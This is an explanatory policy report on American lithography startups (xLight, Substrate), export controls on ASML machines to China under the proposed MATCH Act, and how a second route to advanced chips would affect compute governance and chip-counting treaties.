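The government has put its lithography money into xLight, a Californian startup chaired by Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) describes a $150 million award for a prototype light source at Albany. *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the government receives shares in return, which could make it xLight's largest shareholder. By June 2026 the company was in talks to raise another $350 million from private investors.

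xLight is building a free-electron laser. The light comes from an accelerator, as in Substrate's reported design, and builds up into an intense beam. The difference is what happens to the beam. Substrate would use it in its own lithography tools, while xLight's source would slot into the machines that chipmakers already use, as Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, explains. xLight says it could reach wavelengths as short as 2 nm. But the mirrors in ASML's machines reflect only light close to 13.5 nm, so today's machines would gain brightness and not resolution.

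A brighter light source could still raise output substantially, because a machine with more light can expose each wafer faster, provided its moving stages keep up. If a better source added a third to the output of the 300 or so EUV machines already installed, the gain would equal about 100 new machines, about as many as ASML plans to make in 2028. Substrate's Texas plant would match the output of about four machines. If it works, improving the existing machines is therefore the better way to get more AI chips soon.

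xLight's plan would do much less for American independence. ASML would still make the rest of the machine, and the present light source comes from San Diego, so xLight would replace one American-made part with another. *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* (Liang, 2026) describes light as a "utility-scale service", which implies that many machines would depend on a shared source. The same weakness worried Biden's officials about Substrate.

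ASML may not want xLight's light source either. The source has to work with ASML's optics and controls, so xLight can hardly install it without ASML's help. In September 2026 ASML turned down accelerator-based light and committed to 1,000-watt versions of its own tin source, according to Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*. The refusal counts against xLight both because ASML has a commercial interest in keeping control of the source and because its engineers know better than anyone what a change would involve.

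Substrate avoids this problem by building the whole machine, but it must then solve every other problem itself. Inversion Semiconductor, another startup, has made a similar choice. *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography* (Li, 2026) reports that the company is developing its own accelerator-based platform and promises shorter wavelengths and higher throughput than EUV. This promise is not evidence that Substrate's machine will work, but it means the government could choose between competing proposals.

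The government can fund more than one approach. The award to xLight pays for a prototype. A similar award to Substrate would be more than the company has said it raised, but only 1.5% of the cost of its proposed plant. NIST could release the money in stages, first for independent measurements of speed and alignment, then for working transistors. This would be much safer than giving Substrate the $1 billion it reportedly wanted.

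### A third American option?

The case for Substrate is that it would be an American foundry with its own lithography, a combination no other company building fabs in the United States offers. The two main American options, TSMC Arizona and Intel, both need ASML's machines. TSMC Arizona also belongs to a Taiwanese company that develops its processes in Taiwan, so a war there would cut the Arizona fabs off from much of the expertise they rely on. Intel is American but has struggled to win foundry customers.

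There would be other options besides Substrate. Samsung has a fab project at Taylor, Texas, where it agreed in 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla. *Drone flyover reveals rapid progress at Elon Musk's new ATCF chip fab* (Tyson, 2026) reports that Musk is preparing a Texas site for a plant that would make processors and memory and package them together. That plan covers more of an accelerator's production than Substrate's does.

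An AI accelerator made entirely in the United States would need all of the following.

| Requirement | American supply | Would Substrate provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography for the finest layers | Light source only; ASML assembles the machines in the Netherlands | Yes, for its own fabs |
| Processor wafers | Intel at 18A, TSMC at 4 nm | Yes |
| Deposition, etching and inspection tools | Strong, from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | Possibly some |
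| Masks | Intel makes its own; Tekscend has a plant in Texas | Unclear |
| Resists and other chemicals | Partial; Japanese companies lead in resists | Perhaps its own resist |
| High-bandwidth memory | Very little | No |
| Advanced packaging | Intel in New Mexico; Amkor is building in Arizona | No announced plan |
| Customers | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others | None announced |

Substrate would clearly supply two of the eight. SiliconANGLE's *Substrate raises $100M to do the impossible and reinvent the chipmaking industry* (2025) reports that Proud hopes to save money by making the company's tools in-house. But American companies already sell good deposition and etching machines, and copying them would delay the first chips. Masks for ordinary lithography are less of a worry. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Tekscend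 Photomask* (2026) describes a $223 million expansion at Round Rock. If Substrate uses masks at all, its X-ray masks would be a different product.

Memory is the largest gap. Micron expects the first wafers from its fab in Clay, New York, in 2030, according to *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026). It planned to start in Idaho in mid-2027, but new fabs take time to reach volume. Until then, an accelerator with a Substrate processor would probably need Korean memory. If the aim is to survive the loss of Taiwan, packaging is a bigger problem than memory, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of their memory in South Korea. TSMC had to send its first Blackwell wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, and Substrate would have to do the same with its wafers unless Intel or Amkor had spare capacity.

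Customers may be the hardest thing for Substrate to get. Nvidia and other potential customers already design for TSMC's process and would have to redo much of that work for an unproven foundry. The government could help by ordering defence chips, but these orders are small, and its stake in Intel gives it a financial reason to place them there.

Intel could supply much of what Substrate lacks. It has working fabs, a leading-edge process, packaging plants and some outside customers, and it buys its EUV machines from ASML. If Substrate's tool works, putting it into Intel's fabs would probably produce American chips sooner than building a new foundry around it. IO+ reported preliminary talks between the two companies in 2025. A deal would require Substrate to drop its plan to keep the machine for itself, and Intel to trust a tool that no fab has used in production.

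## How do lithography controls on China work, and what would a second route to advanced chips change?

Lithography is a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The dispute in late 2026 is mostly about older DUV machines, because Chinese chipmakers use them with multipatterning to make advanced chips.

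### Who decides what ASML may sell?

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and under American pressure it has withheld permission to ship EUV machines to China since 2019. In 2023 it also began requiring licences for some DUV machines (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), but Chinese companies could still buy the less capable models. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, puts China's imports of older DUV machines in the hundreds.

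US law can apply to a machine built abroad in two ways. Under the first, a foreign product needs an American licence if US content exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25% for sales to China. The second, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, covers goods made with American technology or software even if they contain no American parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML's machines and the etching tools of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese manufacturer, all rely on some American technology. A company that defied the rule could face fines, seizure of assets or loss of access to that technology.

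Washington has already used these powers on ASML. In October 2023 it cut the threshold for US content to zero for certain DUV machines going to advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024. Washington widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule that December but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries have kept control of their own exports on the understanding that they would roughly follow American policy.

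### What the MATCH Act would do

Congress may now end that arrangement. In April, four senators, two from each party, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It would give allies a deadline, after which American officials would have to impose the controls themselves.

| Time after the bill becomes law | Required step |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Officials start talks with allied governments |
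| 60 days | Officials list the equipment and Chinese facilities to restrict |
| 90 days | Officials brief Congress on the talks and on incentives for allies |
| 150 days | Officials certify that each ally has matched the controls, or that diplomacy has failed |
| Up to 240 days | Last possible deadline, if officials use a single 90-day waiver |

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the first deadline would fall in late May 2027 and the last in late August. Officials could later lift the American controls from any ally that adopted equivalent ones.

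The bill covers every immersion DUV machine and the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in stacked memory. The restrictions apply to all of China, which stops a restricted chipmaker from buying through a front company. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China are exempt. The bill goes further for Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, three other named Chinese companies and all their affiliates, restricting almost any item subject to US law.

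Servicing is probably the most important part. The bill defines it to include installation, repairs, software updates, remote diagnosis and training, and its export limits separately cover components. FDD Action argues that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. This is possible but depends on how well Chinese engineers can maintain them. If a tenth of the machines failed each year, 73 out of 100 would still work after three years, compared with only 30 if a third failed each year. Chinese companies can also stockpile parts before the deadline, a risk noted in the bill.

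The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's was stalled. That month, senators planned to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The White House had not publicly backed them.

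The final text may be milder than the April version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing with a requirement for US permission. The April text already relied on licences, with a policy of refusing them, so the change matters only if officials could now grant some.

### Would tighter limits help China's toolmakers?

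The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. Its foreign ministry says each country should set its own export rules and calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma had already lobbied against the bill in Washington and came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", but that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

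ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from nearly a third in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk. The MATCH Act's sponsors also have a commercial motive. Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) says that foreign companies "backfill" sales that American toolmakers have to refuse. That grievance is fair, but it would exist even if the controls did nothing to slow China.

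ASML's best argument against limits on its sales to China is that they defeat their own purpose. Roger Dassen, its finance chief, says they would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. A Chinese fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk production on an inferior local machine. If it could not buy from ASML, it would have to buy the local machine and help to improve it.

China was already trying to build its own lithography machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from a Shanghai startup, Yuliangsheng. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the technology, partly using components from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The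 government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

All of this happened while ASML was still selling DUV machines to China, so those sales did not stop Beijing from pursuing its own lithography. The bill's sponsors can also answer Dassen by pointing to its text, which would cut off Chinese toolmakers from American and allied components. Dassen is probably right that the bill would bring those toolmakers more customers. But the toolmakers would have to replace foreign parts at the same time, and Chinese fabs would lose machines that work now. The likely result is fewer advanced Chinese chips for some years and a more self-sufficient Chinese industry later.

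Current output suggests that those years matter. The research firm TechInsights found in December 2025 that SMIC had gone beyond its 7 nm process without EUV, though its newest chips remained less dense than TSMC's 5 nm. Volume is a bigger problem than density. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and only 2% in 2027. McGuire supports the MATCH Act, and any forecast for 2027 depends on how many chips SMIC can make, but even if Huawei produced five times as much computing power as he expects that year, it would still produce only a tenth as much as Nvidia.

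A Chinese EUV machine would eventually remove the main limit. If it took 12 years, as ASML's did, it would reach mass production in 2037. But Chinese engineers know that the method works and have ASML's machines to study, so mass production in the early 2030s is plausible.

China also has some of the skills for Substrate's approach. *Experimental demonstration of the mechanism of steady-state microbunching* (Deng, Chao and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in Berlin of a way to make electrons in a ring-shaped accelerator emit much stronger light. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing took part and want to use the method as an EUV source. The experiment did not produce EUV light and was far from a lithography machine, but it addressed the problem of getting enough short-wavelength light out of an accelerator, which Substrate also faces.

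### What Substrate would change

The debate over the MATCH Act has been about existing suppliers, so we have to infer from the law and the technology what effect Substrate would have if it succeeded.

Washington could control exports of Substrate's machine without other governments' agreement. US export rules already list X-ray lithography machines with wavelengths shorter than 193 nm, so Substrate would need a licence to sell one to China even if the MATCH Act failed. However, Substrate does not plan to sell the machine. If it keeps the machines in its own US fabs, there would be no disputes over servicing, resale or allied consent, and officials would only need to control the chips.

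It is hard to control where chips end up. TSMC made large numbers of processor dies for a Chinese customer, Sophgo, and one was found in a Huawei accelerator in 2024. A foundry can obey every rule on machines and still supply a restricted company if it doesn't find out who the real customer is. Substrate would need to vet customers well from the start, when it would also badly need their business.

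Substrate's machine would do little to tighten the existing controls. China already can't buy EUV machines, so an American alternative that it also can't buy wouldn't reduce what it can buy now. The machine also wouldn't give Washington any new authority over the DUV machines that Chinese fabs already own.

Substrate could give Washington more leverage over the Netherlands. The harshest penalty under the Foreign Direct Product Rule is to cut ASML off from American technology. That threat is hard to believe at present because carrying it out would also stop the supply of EUV machines to Intel, TSMC's Arizona fabs and the memory makers on which Nvidia depends. If American fabs could make enough advanced chips with X-ray machines, Washington could accept that loss and carry out the threat, but this would take far more than one plant in Texas.

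If Substrate succeeded, other countries would also learn that its method works. Engineers in China would know that X-rays need not ruin transistors and that an accelerator can run all day, and governments could justify spending far more. The Shenzhen project shows how experienced staff can carry knowledge out of a company even when the machines never leave. Keeping Substrate's tool in the United States would deny imitators a machine to take apart, but it would not stop them from recruiting staff or hacking.

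ASML's EUV machine is hard to copy partly because it depends on so many specialised suppliers. Substrate's main selling points are that its machine would be cheap and built largely in-house, so it would probably have fewer parts that nobody else could produce. If it is much simpler than an EUV machine, it will be a weaker chokepoint.

### Why compute governance depends on few suppliers

Compute governance means overseeing AI development by tracking or restricting the chips it needs. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments can regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms:

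- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building with a heavy demand for power.
- It is excludable, because a government can keep a physical chip from someone, while anyone can copy an algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computing they can do.
- A few companies dominate its supply, including Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in lithography.

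Substrate would directly affect only the last of these. When there are few suppliers, governments can count chips before they spread to thousands of owners. Because advanced AI chips need EUV machines, governments can roughly estimate the upper limit on new compute just by counting the machines.

Later proposals rely on this more heavily. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs. Inspectors would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and track new chips from the factory onwards.

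Counting chips has limits even when few companies supply them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 advances used in two leading models and found that developers with no more than eight H100s could still have made about half of them. Such advances let a developer do more with each chip, so a treaty that caps compute would have to lower the cap over time. Factory records also don't show where chips end up. According to Faisal, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China. One of the bills accompanying the MATCH Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips.

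### A second supplier under US law

Total compute would rise slowly. Ten plants like the one proposed in Texas, each making 10,000 wafers a month, would supply about 22 gigawatts of AI capacity a year. That is about a fifth of the AI capacity that EUV machines could supply in 2030 if half their output went to other products. If each plant cost what Substrate estimates for the first, the ten would cost about $100 billion. Their chips would also need far more memory than the industry can make today.

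The United States would gain leverage over its allies and depend less on Taiwan. Its leverage over China would stay about the same until American supply became large enough to make threats against ASML credible.

An agreement to count chips would need to cover Substrate too, which is easy if the company cooperates. It would be harder for China to trust the count. When ASML sells a machine, the buyer, the seller and the Dutch government all have records of it, and inspectors can compare them. Substrate would build machines for itself, so there would be no sale or export licence to check. Chinese officials would have to trust Washington's count of the machines or send inspectors into the fabs. The United States would probably resist inspections, since an inspector could learn how the machine works. Counting finished wafers as they leave for packaging would reveal less, but inspectors would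 still have to make sure none left by another route.

### The method spreads to several countries

Total compute could rise much further, with more of it outside American control. If China built ten plants of the same size and ran them as well as TSMC does, it could add 22 gigawatts a year, slightly more than Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. China would still have to work out the rest of the chipmaking process.

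A second route to advanced chips would reduce American leverage but not eliminate it. Advanced fabs also need deposition, etching and inspection tools, an area where American and Japanese companies are strong, and AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory. The MATCH Act's coverage of tools for stacked memory would therefore matter more than its coverage of DUV machines. Controls on non-lithography tools are harder to maintain than a ban on EUV, because several companies in several countries make each kind of tool.

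Inspectors would have to count chips in every country with the method, including any that refused to sign the agreement. They could still find a large secret programme by other means. A hidden plant making 10,000 processor wafers a month would also need about 31,000 wafers of DRAM a month. Its annual output would fill data centres costing about $110 billion and drawing 2.2 gigawatts, which would be hard to hide from satellites or a power company.

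A small programme would be easier to hide. Over five years, a line making 1,000 wafers a month would produce enough chips to draw about a gigawatt of power, and the owner could spread them across many ordinary-looking sites. This might be acceptable under an agreement that restricted only the very largest training runs, but not under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, because its threshold is 16 chips.

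If the method spread to China, China might become more willing to negotiate limits on advanced chips, though an agreement would be harder to verify. A country that can't make many of these chips has little to give up in such a deal, and may see chip counting as a way to keep it behind. With its own supply, China could offer real limits in return for American ones.

The first case could turn into the second. Chipmakers began using EUV in volume around 2019, and China's first known prototype appeared about six years later but had not yet produced working chips. If Substrate reached volume production in 2030 and its method took as long to copy, a foreign prototype would appear in about 2036. A simpler machine could take less time to copy, so governments that want to count chips where they are made may have only a few years while one country controls the new method.
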